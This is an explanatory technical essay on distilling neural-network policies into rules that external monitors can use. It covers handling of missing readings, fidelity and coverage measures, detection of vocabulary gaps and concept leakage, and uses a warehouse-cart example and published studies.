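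### Ways to handle missing facts

One remedy is to state explicitly that the reading is missing. The grounding function adds the term NoReading, and the explainer publishes a separate rule for what the policy does in that case. This works only if the cart reports the failure. If the monitor's own sensor has failed, the cart may still detect the person, and a rule about NoReading would then give the wrong prediction.

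Another option is to check the data before applying the rules. The Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard since 2017, does this with closed-world conditions called shapes. A shape for the cart could require every State to have exactly one distance and one speed. *A Review of SHACL* (Pareti and Konstantinidis, 2021) gives the example of a shape that requires every employee to have an office number. An employee without one violates the shape, whereas an OWL reasoner would only treat the number as unknown. The validation report identifies the record and property at fault, so a monitor could ask the cart to send the distance again, but SHACL does not predict what the cart will do in the meantime.

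If a shape applies to all members of the class State, a cart that sends no records passes the check, because there is nothing to validate. Pareti and Konstantinidis point out that a shape can instead target a particular node, which SHACL checks even if it is absent from the data. A monitor could target each cart on the site and require it to have at least one recent state.

SHACL can also check the results after the rules have run. A shape that requires every state to have exactly one predicted action detects states where no rule applied and states where rules disagreed. SHACL processors aren't required to draw inferences, so the monitor should run the reasoner first and validate the original data together with the inferences. The ontology must not declare the predicted action functional, or the reasoner will stop at the first disagreement.

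A third option is a rule language that makes the closed-world assumption. W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 RL* (2026) describes one in which a rule can require a fact to be absent. The processor applies such a rule only after it finishes all the rules that could produce that fact. An explainer could therefore write "go if no rule has given stop" almost literally. The language can also find a minimum, such as the distance to the nearest person. It is still a working draft, so its details may change. It seems to continue W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Rules* (2025).

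| Approach | Result when the distance is missing | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| SWRL with explicit conditions | No prediction | Nothing more |
| SWRL with a rule for NoReading | The action the policy takes without a reading | Access to the policy, and a cart that reports sensor failures |
| SWRL with SHACL | No prediction, but a report of what is missing | A shape for the required properties |
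| Closed-world rules with a default | "Go", unless the default also requires a distance | A language that can test for absent facts |

SWRL with SHACL is probably the best starting point for most monitors, because it doesn't base predictions on missing readings and works without access to the policy. The operator can add a rule for NoReading after querying the network.

### Letting the ontology guide the tree

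An ontology can also influence which rules the explainer extracts. Trepan Reloaded, which Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, introduced, is a version of TREPAN that prefers to test general concepts. TREPAN normally chooses a test by its information gain, which measures how well the test separates the network's different outputs. The new version multiplies the gain of a feature X by

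log k(X) / log n,

where n is the number of concepts in the ontology and k(X) is the number of those that are special cases of X, including X itself. In an ontology with 13 concepts, one with 12 special cases keeps 97% of its gain and one with two keeps 27%. A feature that is missing from the ontology gets a gain of zero.

Confalonieri and colleagues expected people to find general concepts easier to understand. They trained one neural network to predict heart disease and another loan decisions, then extracted six trees from each, three with an ontology and three without. Each of the 63 participants worked with the trees from one domain, without knowing which trees used an ontology. They classified cases, judged statements about which features affect a decision, compared pairs of trees, and suggested what an applicant or patient could change to get a different outcome.

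| Task | Correct with TREPAN | Correct with Trepan Reloaded | Average time with TREPAN | Average time with Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
| Judge a statement | 78% | 90% | 28 s | 21 s |
| Suggest a change | 49% | 67% | 117 s | 58 s |

Participants also tended to rate the ontology-based trees as easier to understand. These trees were slightly simpler, but in the first two tasks the advantage remained after Confalonieri and colleagues controlled for complexity. The participants were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers, and 28 had a PhD, so other readers might find both kinds of tree harder to understand.

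Fidelity fell only slightly, from 89.3% to 88.2% for heart disease and from 92.8% to 92.6% for loans. However, the weighting can mislead readers about what the network relies on. In the small loan tree, Gender became the first test partly because it is a more general concept than being married or self-employed. The tree could not test credit history or education because the ontology had no concepts for them. A reader might conclude that the network decides mainly by gender, when the tree's shape is partly due to the choice of ontology.

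General concepts are no easier for a software monitor than specific ones. If the cart brakes earlier for forklifts than for other vehicles, a preference for Vehicle over Forklift would only hide the difference. The zero weight for features outside the ontology is more useful because it lets the explainer write every test in the shared vocabulary. An explainer could keep the zero weight but replace the preference for general concepts with a preference for terms that the monitor can ground reliably.

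## Measuring how faithful the rules are

When Confalonieri and colleagues report that a tree agrees with its network in 88.2% of cases, the figure is an average over one test set. On a different set, the same tree could score much higher or lower. A fidelity figure therefore needs a stated distribution D, which gives each state s a share D(s) of the total:

F_D = Σ_s D(s) · 1[h(s) = π(s)].

The last term is 1 if the rules' action h(s) is the same as the policy's action π(s), and 0 if they differ.

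### Which states to count

In the cart example, the rule *stop if Near, otherwise go* has a fidelity of 75% when all eight states are equally likely. If people stand only 2 or 3 metres ahead, four states remain, and they include both of the rule's errors. Its fidelity then drops to 50%, although neither the rule nor the policy has changed.

A monitor that watches the cart at work needs the rules' fidelity on the logged states, which the cart visits while its network is driving. But a monitor that uses the rules to simulate the next few seconds needs their fidelity on the states that the rules lead to. Suppose a fast cart starts 4 metres from a person and moves 1 metre per step. The policy goes at 4 metres and stops at 3, while the rule keeps going until 2. The rule agrees with the policy in one of the two states on the policy's path, and in two of the three states on its own path. It therefore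 scores higher on its own path, even though it stops the cart 1 metre closer to the person than the policy would.

The score can also fall when a model of the agents has to rely on its own earlier outputs. In *Staged Semantic Distillation*, Niu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to imitate 200 language-model agents that trade in a simulated market, where each decision depends partly on what the agent wrote earlier. The network's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy for buying and its accuracy for selling, was 0.83 when it received the agents' recorded history and 0.78 when it used its own earlier outputs. A simulation based on rules instead of a neural network has the same problem.

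For some monitors, only a few states matter, such as those where a site norm applies. If these make up a share q of all states and overall fidelity is F, the rules may be wrong in a share of them as large as (1 − F)/q. The drone decision trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* had an average fidelity of 97.9%. At that fidelity, the rules could be wrong in every state of a category that makes up 2% of the log.

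Fidelity also treats all errors alike. Suppose the monitor is a vehicle waiting to cross in front of the cart. If the rule predicts "stop" and the cart goes, they may collide, and the loss is 100. If the rule predicts "go" and the cart stops, the vehicle waits unnecessarily, and the loss is 1. With all eight states equally likely, *stop if Near, otherwise go* makes one error of each kind, for an average loss of 101/8, or about 12.6. Always predicting "go" has a fidelity of only 50%, but its average loss is 4/8, or 0.5. These are the monitor's losses, whereas VIPER's weights measure what the agent would lose. An explainer who doesn't know the monitor's losses can report the error rate separately for each predicted action.

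### Coverage

Coverage is the share of states in which at least one rule applies. If the cart's rule set is just *stop if Near*, with no default, it covers four of the eight states and is right in three of those four. Adding "otherwise go" raises coverage to 100% but doesn't make the stopping rule more accurate.

Making rules more accurate often reduces their coverage. In an early trial reported in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) accepted only rules that held in at least 90% of the logged cases they applied to. So few rules qualified that none applied to any test decision. An explainer should therefore report coverage together with fidelity on the covered states.

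High coverage may also result from an agent spending more time in situations that its rules describe, as Liu points out. Liu trained eight agents on the pole-balancing task CartPole in the normal way, then trained them again while forcing them to obey rules extracted from their own earlier behaviour. Average coverage rose from 48% to 76%, but agreement between the rules and the network in covered states fell from 89% to 68%. Both changes occurred in all eight cases.

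### The return when the rules act

Another common measure is return, the total reward the rules earn when they control the agent in place of the network. A surrogate can earn almost the full return while rarely choosing the action the policy would choose, as in the task that Bastani and colleagues constructed.

A surrogate's fidelity can be a poor guide to its return. SILVER, a method from 2025, explains a policy using Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended it to tasks with many actions. They grouped states by their Shapley values, with one group per action, and picked a state on the boundary between each pair of groups. They then recorded the policy's action in each boundary state and fitted readable surrogates to those actions. In the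 video game MsPacman, a surrogate that agreed with its policy in 82.9% of states played badly. In RoadRunner, another game, a tree that agreed in only 54.7% of states played better than the original policy.

These surrogates imitated different policies in different games, so they aren't directly comparable. They also had very little training data, with 36 boundary states in MsPacman and 153 in RoadRunner. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), the successor to this method, fitted surrogates to all the states that the policy visited. In LunarLander, the spacecraft-landing task, it compared two surrogates of the same policy, a decision tree and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to score each action. The tree agreed with the policy more often but earned less than a quarter of the regression's reward.

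Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) found a similar gap in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*. They trained a network to prevent overloads in a simulated electricity grid by changing how lines connect at substations, then distilled it into a tree with 100 leaves. The tree matched the network's first choice among 219 actions in 78.3% of test states. Agreement rose to 99.9% when a match anywhere in the top three choices counted, but the 78.3% figure is the relevant one for a monitor that has to plan around a single predicted action. When the tree ran the grid itself, it lasted the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network.

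| Task | Surrogate | Agreement with the policy | Return compared with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman | Logistic regression | 82.9% | Noticeably lower |
| RoadRunner | Decision tree | 54.7% | Slightly higher |
| LunarLander | Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| LunarLander | Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |
| Power grid | Decision tree | 78.3% | 123.3% |

Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network was only partly trained and sometimes sampled poor actions, while the tree consistently took the most common one. Even so, the tree briefly pushed one line above 120% of its limit in an episode it completed. Dmitruka and Freivalds also measured agreement only in states where at least one line was above 85% of its limit. These states probably matter most to a monitor, but the result doesn't show how well the tree predicts the policy when the lines are less heavily loaded.

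Percentages of return can also mislead, because they depend on where the reward scale has its zero. If a surrogate's return is 20 and the policy's is 10, the surrogate scores 200%. Adding 100 points to every episode would change that score to 109%. In LunarLander, where rewards can be negative, one of the surrogates in *ReShap* scored −1,471%.

For monitoring, fidelity should be the main measure and return a secondary one, the reverse of what Qian and colleagues conclude. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, Ringer and Tokic's tree earned a return of 5,023 and its network 8,898, but even such a large gap doesn't show how often the two choose different actions. *ORCAID* (2026), which extracts rules for continuous actions, describes a pendulum task where small deviations in the action can have a large effect on stability.

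### What to compare a fidelity figure with

Some policies are easy to match. In both Atari games in *ReShap*, one of the trained policies took the same action in every state, so any surrogate that learned that action had 100% fidelity. It therefore helps to compare the rules with a constant guess, which always predicts the policy's most common action.

For the power grid, a single leaf receives 89.6% of the samples and always gives the same action. If this share also holds for the test states, the other leaves can correctly predict the policy's action in at most 10.4% of all states. Always predicting the large leaf's action would then match the policy in at least 67.9% of states, so all the other leaves together add at most about 10 percentage points.

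A stochastic policy also limits how high fidelity can go, so Niu and colleagues measured how often the original agents repeated their own decisions. They gave the language model the same 1,998 situations about 20 times each. When the model had to write a new market analysis before each decision, it reproduced its recorded decisions with a balanced accuracy of 0.79. The surrogate reproduced them with a balanced accuracy of 0.73, which is 92% of the model's score. The 92% is less impressive than it looks, because a constant guess has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, which is already 64% of the model's score.

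A rule's fidelity can exceed the policy's self-agreement, which is how often two independent decisions by the policy in the same state match. Suppose a cart in a certain state stops with probability 0.8 and otherwise keeps moving. Two independent decisions match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a rule that always predicts "stop" is right 80% of the time. No rule can do better in this state, so the upper limit on fidelity here is 0.8.

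For continuous actions, such as a force or a steering angle, exact matches are too rare to be useful. Al-Tamari and Kadour instead used the mean squared error and a correlation score, which they reported separately from how long the tree kept the pole balanced. Both measures can hide errors that matter. A rule that is wrong by 0.1 at every step has the same mean squared error, 0.01, as one that is perfect for 99 steps and then wrong by 1. A rule that always predicts twice the true force has a perfect correlation with it. A better measure for a monitor is probably the share of steps in which the error stays within a tolerance, such as the clearance it needs to pass the cart safely.

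### Liu's six properties

Liu's study directly tests whether one good score implies another. It treats auditability, meaning how well someone can check an agent, as six separate properties and examines eight independently trained agents on each of two tasks, CartPole and Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm).

All the agents on a task shared one vocabulary. Liu divided each measurement into four bins, chose the bin edges from runs of a random policy before training, and then kept them fixed. This gave 256 possible combinations of bins in CartPole and 4,096 in Acrobot. Each rule linked one combination to one action. Liu accepted a rule if the agent chose that action in at least eight of the logged cases with that combination, and in at least 70% of them.

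| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Replay the logged steps in the simulator | All steps matched |
| Lossless coding | Compress the log and restore it | Exact, but the file was larger than with a standard compressor |
| Rule coverage | Count the decisions to which the combined rules of all eight agents apply | 98.3% in CartPole, 95.7% in Acrobot |
| Behavioural agreement | Compare the actions of two agents in fresh states | 51.4% in CartPole, not tested in Acrobot |
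| Composition quality | Let the combined rules control the task | 206 points in CartPole, where four of the eight agents scored 500 alone |
| Reliability of value estimates | Choose actions using estimates of future reward | Failed in both tasks |

Liu measured rule overlap as the number of rules two agents share divided by the number of distinct rules they have between them. Average overlap across all 28 pairs of CartPole agents was 0.56. Liu compared behaviour for one pair, whose overlap was 0.58. Their rules gave the same action for all 77 conditions they shared, but when Liu put both networks in 10,000 fresh states, half from each agent's runs, they chose the same action only 51.4% of the time. Guessing the more common action in each half would have been right 51.3% of the time. Liu had predicted beforehand that agents with similar rules would mostly agree.

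The cart shows how this can happen. Written out as eight state-action pairs each, the policy and the Near rule share six of ten different pairs, an overlap of 0.6. Yet they agree only half the time if people stand at 2 and 3 metres. Overlap counts every condition once, however often it occurs. Liu's two agents also behaved very differently depending on whose runs the states came from. Each used both actions about equally in its own runs, but in 5,000 states from the other's runs, one agent took a single action 4,994 times and the other took a single action every time.

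Liu suggests that the bins may also have been too coarse, so two agents could share a rule about a bin but disagree in most of the states inside it. Another possible reason is that the rules came from actions the agents sampled during training, while the comparison used the preferred actions of the finished networks. This mismatch had a large effect in Acrobot, where the combined rules' return improved from −443 to −142 when Liu rebuilt the rules from the networks' preferred actions.

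The 51.4% figure compares two agents, so it does not measure the fidelity of the rules. The rules agreed with their own network in 89% of covered states on average. The result is a reason not to use one agent's rules to predict another. Even if two carts have had the same training and their rule sets look alike, a monitor still has to test each set against its own cart.

Liu also shows why the agents need to use the same bins. When each agent set its own bin edges, the edges of a given bin differed between agents by up to 0.157 in the units of the measurement.

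The study is a single-author preprint on two small simulated tasks, and the agreement figure comes from one pair of agents. That is enough to show that agents with overlapping rules can behave differently, but not to estimate how often they do.

### How many checks are enough

If about 300 independent checks find no disagreement, we can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below 1%. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks, again with no disagreement. In general, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n after n checks without a disagreement. The same calculation applies to the random batches that replace equivalence questions.

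Each disagreement found raises the number of checks needed. Supporting a disagreement rate below 1% takes about 475 checks with one disagreement and about 630 with two. A monitor that can handle more false alarms can accept a higher rate, which takes fewer checks to support.

A claim about particular states has to be checked on those states. If a fast cart comes within 1 metre of a person in one of every 1,000 logged states, a log needs about 300,000 states to contain 300 such cases. An operator can avoid needing such a large log by querying the network about simulated cases.

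The checks also have to be independent, and consecutive states usually aren't. The drone study tested its trees on 20,000 held-out state-action pairs. If these were independent, the margin of error for a fidelity of 97.9% would be about 0.2 percentage points. But the training data contained about 100 pairs per episode, so 20,000 pairs may come from only about 200 episodes. If the trees were either right or wrong throughout an episode, the margin would be about 2 points. The actual margin is probably in between, and one can estimate it by resampling whole episodes instead of single states, as Liu did when comparing the two agents.

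### Errors over many steps

A long prediction can contain many errors even when fidelity per step is high. If errors are independent and fidelity is 97.9%, the chance of no disagreement in 100 steps is 0.979¹⁰⁰, or about 12%. For 200 steps it is about 1.4%. For a 90% chance of no disagreement in 100 steps, the rules would need a fidelity of about 99.9% per step.

Real errors tend to come in clusters, because a rule that fails in one state is likely to fail in the next, nearly identical one. If errors always came in runs of ten, with the same average fidelity, a new run would start at about 0.21% of steps, and the chance of passing 100 steps without a disagreement would rise to about 81%. An explainer can avoid assumptions about independence by reporting how long the rules typically remain correct. This matters less to a monitor that observes the cart again before each prediction, because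 an error then doesn't carry over to the next step.

Errors in extracted rules often affect statistics about many runs less than they affect the prediction of a single run. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* used its trees to calculate how often drones would collide in runs of up to 200 steps. Although nearly all such runs probably contain at least one wrong prediction, the calculation for seven drones gave an upper limit of 0.41%, close to the 0.38% found in simulations with the original networks. The calculation allowed for errors in the trees by sometimes replacing a leaf's action with a random one, based on how often that leaf had been wrong in held-out data. Removing this adjustment changed the estimate for the paper's main test only from 0.3% to 0.25%. Wrong actions may therefore have little effect on how often an event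 happens, provided they don't systematically favour or prevent it. They can still mislead a monitor that needs to predict where a particular drone will be.

### Matching the behaviour and giving the cause

Suppose everyone who crossed the cart's path while the operator recorded its log wore a yellow vest. The rules *stop if a person is near* and *stop if a yellow vest is near* then match the log equally well, so no fidelity figure computed from this log can distinguish them. If the network responds to people, the vest rule matches only because everyone wore a vest. Someone who reads that rule learns something false about the cart, and the rule will mispredict what the cart does when a visitor walks by without a vest.

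In the power-grid study, the tree and the network seem to depend on different information. Dmitruka and Freivalds scrambled one input at a time and measured how much this affected each model. The network depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree depended mainly on which connection points the equipment was attached to. The difference may be smaller than it appears, because the connections help determine where the power flows, and scrambling related inputs can give misleading results. Dmitruka and Freivalds point out that grid operators also think in terms of connections, which could make the tree easier to check. But they warn that its rules may transfer poorly to cases with the same connections but different loads.

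One reply to the objection is that a monitor only needs to predict what the agent will do, not know why. If everyone on the site must wear a vest, the rule about vests is as useful to a crossing vehicle as the rule about people. This reply works well for routine traffic planning as long as conditions stay the same, but poorly for safety checks, because a monitor should be prepared for a person without a vest.

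A better reply is that the operator can test for wrong reasons by showing the network a person without a vest, then a vest hanging on a rack, and comparing its actions with what each rule predicts. In these new states, the rule about vests has a fidelity of zero. On this view, the objection applies to fidelity measured only on logged states, and the remedy is to include states in which things that usually occur together appear separately. However, the test requires access to the network or control over the cart's surroundings, so an outside monitor has to wait for such a case to happen by chance.

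Researchers already use tests of this kind. In a separate experiment, Liu trained one agent to act on messages from another, then replaced the message and kept everything else the same. The receiver's probability of choosing an action changed by 0.998 on average, which is strong evidence that the message caused the choice in that game. Niu and colleagues swapped encoded texts, such as market analyses, between the simulated traders. This changed 64.7% of the surrogate's decisions, compared with 12.8% when the texts came from a similar trader. Their test shows that the surrogate uses the texts, but not that it uses them as the original agents do. Testing that would require making the same swaps for both and checking whether their decisions change in the same cases.

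Even if the rules pass every such test, they don't describe how the network arrives at its actions. Two networks can respond identically to every input and still perform different calculations. This doesn't affect predictions about the cart as it is now, but it matters if the operator plans to modify or retrain the network, because the two networks may behave differently after the same change.

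## Adding concepts the vocabulary lacks

Some disagreements between the rules and the policy come from badly learned rules, and others from a gap in the vocabulary. To tell them apart, the explainer can group the disagreements by cell, where a cell is the set of all states that the vocabulary describes identically. If the policy nearly always takes one action in a cell and the rules give another, the explainer can correct the rules using existing terms. If the policy takes different actions within the same cell, no rule in this vocabulary can match the policy in every state of that cell.

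A mixed cell can have causes other than a missing term. The policy may be stochastic, which an operator can check by giving the network exactly the same observation several times. The grounding function may also have put some states in the wrong cell, which a person can check by looking at a sample of the cell's states. If neither is the cause, the policy is probably responding to something that the vocabulary doesn't describe.

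A mixed cell c lowers the best achievable fidelity by P(c) · (1 − max_a P(a | c)), so the explainer can rank the cells by this loss. With the terms Near and Fast, the cart has two mixed cells, one where it is slow with a person Near and one where it is fast with nobody Near. Each lowers the best achievable fidelity by 1/4 · 1/2 = 1/8.

### From a cluster of errors to a new term

The repair then takes five steps:

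1. Collect the states in the costliest mixed cells, with the policy's action in each.
2. Propose a term that holds where the policy takes one action and fails where it takes the other.
3. Write or train a grounding function for the term.
4. Extract the rules again with the larger vocabulary.
5. Compare the new rules with the policy on fresh states that played no part in the earlier steps.

For the cart, Within1m would separate the stops from the goes in the slow cell, and Within3m would separate them in the fast one. Someone comparing the two cells may notice that the cart stops further from the person when it is moving fast, and propose the single term WithinStoppingDistance. An operator can test this by changing one thing at a time in a simulator, for instance by moving the person from 4 metres away to 3 without changing the cart's speed.

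The fresh states in step 5 are necessary because a useless term can separate a small cluster by luck. Suppose a mixed cell contains five logged stops and five logged goes. A term that holds at random half the time separates them perfectly with probability 2/2¹⁰, or 1 in 512. If the explainer tries 1,000 such terms, which a language model can easily supply, about two will look perfect.

### Detecting that no term fits

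Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, built a system that can detect when its vocabulary lacks a concept needed to answer a user's question. The user asks why an agent followed its plan instead of a different one. The user also supplies the concepts for the answer, and the system trains a detector for each from examples.

If the user's plan fails at some action, the system looks for a missing precondition, a concept that must hold for the action to work. It starts with every concept that was absent when the action failed. Then it samples nearby states where the action works and removes any concept that is absent from at least one of them. If no concepts are left, it reports that the vocabulary is insufficient.

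Replacing "the action works" with "the policy chooses the action" adapts the same search to a policy. Suppose a monitor asks why the cart didn't go when it was fast and a person was 3 metres away. If the vocabulary contains Near, Fast and their negations, the absent concepts are "Near" and "not Fast". But the cart does go when it is fast and the person is 4 metres away, and both concepts are absent then too. The search therefore deletes both and correctly reports a gap in the vocabulary.

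The search can also return an empty list when the vocabulary is sufficient. The terms Fast, Within1m and Within3m are enough to describe the cart's policy, but the search finds no answer to the monitor's question because the cart sometimes goes when it is fast and sometimes when a person is within 3 metres. The missing condition is a combination of terms, "not Fast or not Within3m". Sreedharan and colleagues handle such cases by adding combinations to the list of concepts. Looking for mixed cells avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on which combinations someone has listed.

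Detector errors caused false alarms too. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, some detectors missed the correct concept in states where the action worked, so the search deleted it and ended with an empty list. The final version therefore updates a probability for each concept instead of deleting it after one observation. If the detectors are perfect, the starting probability is 1/2 and the concept holds in a share p of all states, then after n successful actions with the concept present the probability is

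1 / (1 + pⁿ).

For a concept that holds in half of all states, ten successes give 99.9% confidence. For one that holds in 99.9% of states, even 100 successes give only about 52%, because the concept would almost always have been present anyway. One of the correct explanations in Montezuma's Revenge had a confidence of 0.51 for this reason.

The system found the right concept in all of its tests, which also included variants of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The right concept was on the list each time, so the tests don't measure how well the system would do if it were missing. For that case, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest highlighting the parts of the image that matter most to the agent, asking the user for a concept about those parts, and testing whether it answers the question. The highlighted image, called a saliency map, is probably more useful as a prompt than as an explanation. People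 who saw saliency maps after a failed move took 134 seconds on average to finish a Sokoban level, while people who were told the missing precondition took 44 seconds.

### Building terms from simpler ones

Candidate terms can also come from programs that imitate the agent. In *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi (2023) recorded trained agents in a maze and in small versions of the games Asterix and Space Invaders. They cut the recordings into short sequences and searched for programs that reproduce the agent's actions in each. The programs use basic operations, such as reading the object at a grid position and checking whether it is a wall. When the same fragment appears in several programs, the DreamCoder system turns it into a named function that later programs can reuse. DreamCoder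 found 17 functions for the maze, 4 for Asterix and 15 for Space Invaders.

If a new term is defined by a function built from basic operations, any monitor that can carry out those operations can compute it. But if the operations use only terms already in the vocabulary, the function has the same value throughout each cell, so it can make the rules shorter but can't raise the best achievable fidelity. To separate a mixed cell, the function has to use something the vocabulary leaves out, such as the measured distance.

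These programs reproduced sequences of at most about 50 steps, while a full run can last 1,000, and Eberhardinger and colleagues warn that the resulting explanations can be wrong. When a language model wrote the programs, it extracted more functions for its library than DreamCoder did, but many of them did the same thing in different ways. In both games, the language model did worse with the library than without it, and in Space Invaders it used complicated functions where basic operations would have been enough. In a shared ontology, every monitor would have to store and ground these duplicate functions.

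### Concepts from inside AlphaZero

An operator with access to the network can start looking for new terms there. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, for chess concepts that people lack. They represent a concept as a vector v, a direction in the network's internal activations. If z is the list of activations for a position, the dot product v·z measures how strongly the concept is present.

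Before each move, AlphaZero compares possible continuations. The method looks for a vector with few non-zero entries that satisfies

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the continuation that AlphaZero prefers and z⁻ from a worse one. The concept is therefore something that the preferred plan increases. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Two filters removed most of the concept vectors. The first kept only teachable concepts, meaning that another network improved faster at positions involving the concept after seeing examples. The second kept only those containing information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second a further 27.1%. If the second figure refers to what was left after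 the first filter, fewer than 2 in 100 passed both.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to find the right moves in positions that illustrate the concepts, before and after studying AlphaZero's choices. Their moves matched AlphaZero's more often afterwards. Four people are too few to estimate the effect reliably, but the result suggests that an expert can learn a concept from examples without having a name for it. Schut and colleagues say these concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

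The teachability filter would be the easiest part for an explainer to adopt. Before adding a term to the ontology, the explainer could give the monitor examples and test whether it applies the term correctly in new states. Chess concepts of this kind might still be hard to use for monitoring, because they describe plans over several moves and a grounding function often takes only the current state as input.

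### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words for what machines have learned, because humans and machines divide up the world differently and a familiar word can mislead. For example, a single unit in a language model was found to track whether a text was positive or negative, and researchers called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word such as "sentiment_M" would remind researchers that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one.

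Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are worth adding even if a long description in existing words can express any concept. Such descriptions are cumbersome and don't combine easily with other words, whereas "house" can become part of "houseboat". This argument is convincing for people but weaker for a software monitor, which can store a definition of any length under an arbitrary label. The difficulty for a monitor is telling when the term applies. Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

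Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) later taught language models new words in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained only each new word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The new words could make a model's answers more flattering, less correct, or longer or shorter. The models could also describe what a new word meant. To test a description, the researchers put it in the prompt and measured whether it had the intended effect on the model's output.

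Some descriptions contained machine-only synonyms, which are words that seem unrelated to people but have a similar effect on the model. This is a problem for monitoring because a definition might work for the model that wrote it but mean something different to everyone else. The embedding is even less portable, since a different model can't interpret its numbers. A new term helps a monitor only if the monitor can apply it, so the explainer should check whether the monitor, given the definition, identifies the same states as the explainer.

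### When a detector reveals more than its term

Sometimes a trained detector fills a gap in the vocabulary without anyone noticing. Suppose a developer builds a new cart controller in two parts. The first gives a score between 0 and 1 for Near, and the second chooses the action from this score alone. If the developer trains both parts together, the score can come to contain whatever helps the second part choose:

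| State | Does Near hold? | Score for Near | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow at 1 m, fast at 1 or 2 m | yes | 0.9 | stop |
| Slow at 2 m | yes | 0.6 | go |
| Fast at 3 m | no | 0.4 | stop |
| Slow at 3 or 4 m, fast at 4 m | no | 0.1 | go |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector classifies Near correctly in all eight states. But the scores of 0.6 and 0.4 also reveal the cart's speed, which the definition of Near doesn't cover. Because of this concept leakage, rules based on the scores have a fidelity of 8 of 8, although rules based on Near itself can reach at most 6 of 8. If the explainer publishes the score-based rules as rules about Near, their stated meaning is false, and a monitor that measures the distance directly will be right in at most six states.

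*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of leakage in image classification, where a model encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". It notes that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly affect the model's performance. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes leakage to training, which requires a representation to contain information about the concept it predicts but doesn't prevent it from containing other information.

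There are several ways to measure leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses the quantity

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the output (here the action), c the true values of the concepts, ĉ the detector's scores, and H the remaining uncertainty. If we know only whether Near holds, the cart's actions are split three to one, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.81 bits. The scores remove all of it, so the leakage is 0.81 bits. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* instead trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, and measures how much better the second performs.

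A model can score low on such a measure because it bypasses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four types of concept-based image classifier, with one training run each. Its score was how much more information the predicted concepts carry about the label than the true concepts do. The standard type scored 0.052, the leakiest 0.108, and one called ECBM only 0.002. But ECBM predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concepts had little to leak. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts bypassing the concepts in this way as a possible source of leakage itself.

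The simplest remedy is to round the score to true or false before passing it on. In the example, fidelity then falls to 6 of 8, which exposes the missing term. Rounding doesn't help if the detector has shifted, for example if "Near" switches on at 3 metres when the cart is fast and off at 2 metres when it is slow. The explainer can find this error by comparing the detector with independent distance measurements. A leaky detector can also help with the repair, because the unusual scores of 0.6 and 0.4 occur in exactly the two states that the vocabulary fails to separate from their neighbours.

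### Policies that act through concepts

Leakage matters most for concept-based policies, which choose every action from predicted concepts. *CDE* (2025) reviews three such systems, including LICORICE, and criticizes all three for needing someone to define the concepts in advance. Its own method uses segmentation masks, which outline the objects in an image. The method treats the output of a vision-language model as a noisy training signal, so the policy doesn't depend directly on that output being right. Masks can be used in many environments, but a monitor would still need terms for what the objects are and how they relate.

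*Prism* (2026) instead lets the system discover its own concepts, which are numbered rather than named. An agent that played the board game Go through these concepts won all its games against the program GnuGo. To find out which concepts mattered, the researchers replaced the agent's moves with random legal ones whenever a given concept was active. This lowered the win rate by 9.4 percentage points for the most common concept, active in 33% of states, and by 48.2 points for another that was active in only 15.4%. A rule about "concept 16" could therefore describe the agent's most important decisions, but an outside monitor can't apply it without a definition of the concept or a copy of its detector.

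Raman and colleagues tested their policies by correcting a random half of the concepts while the agent was running. Policies with concepts chosen for their effect on decisions still earned the most reward, 87% more than the alternatives in the grid world. An operator could look for leakage the same way, by changing the value of Near and checking whether the action changes as the rules predict. If it doesn't, the policy is probably relying on something else.

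### What a new term costs

Someone has to define each new term, ground it and teach it to every monitor. If ten monitors have different sensors, they may need ten detectors, each with its own labelled images and errors. A new term can also double the number of cells, so the explainer needs a longer log to support the rules. Until every monitor has learned the term, the explainer has to maintain a second rule set that doesn't use it.

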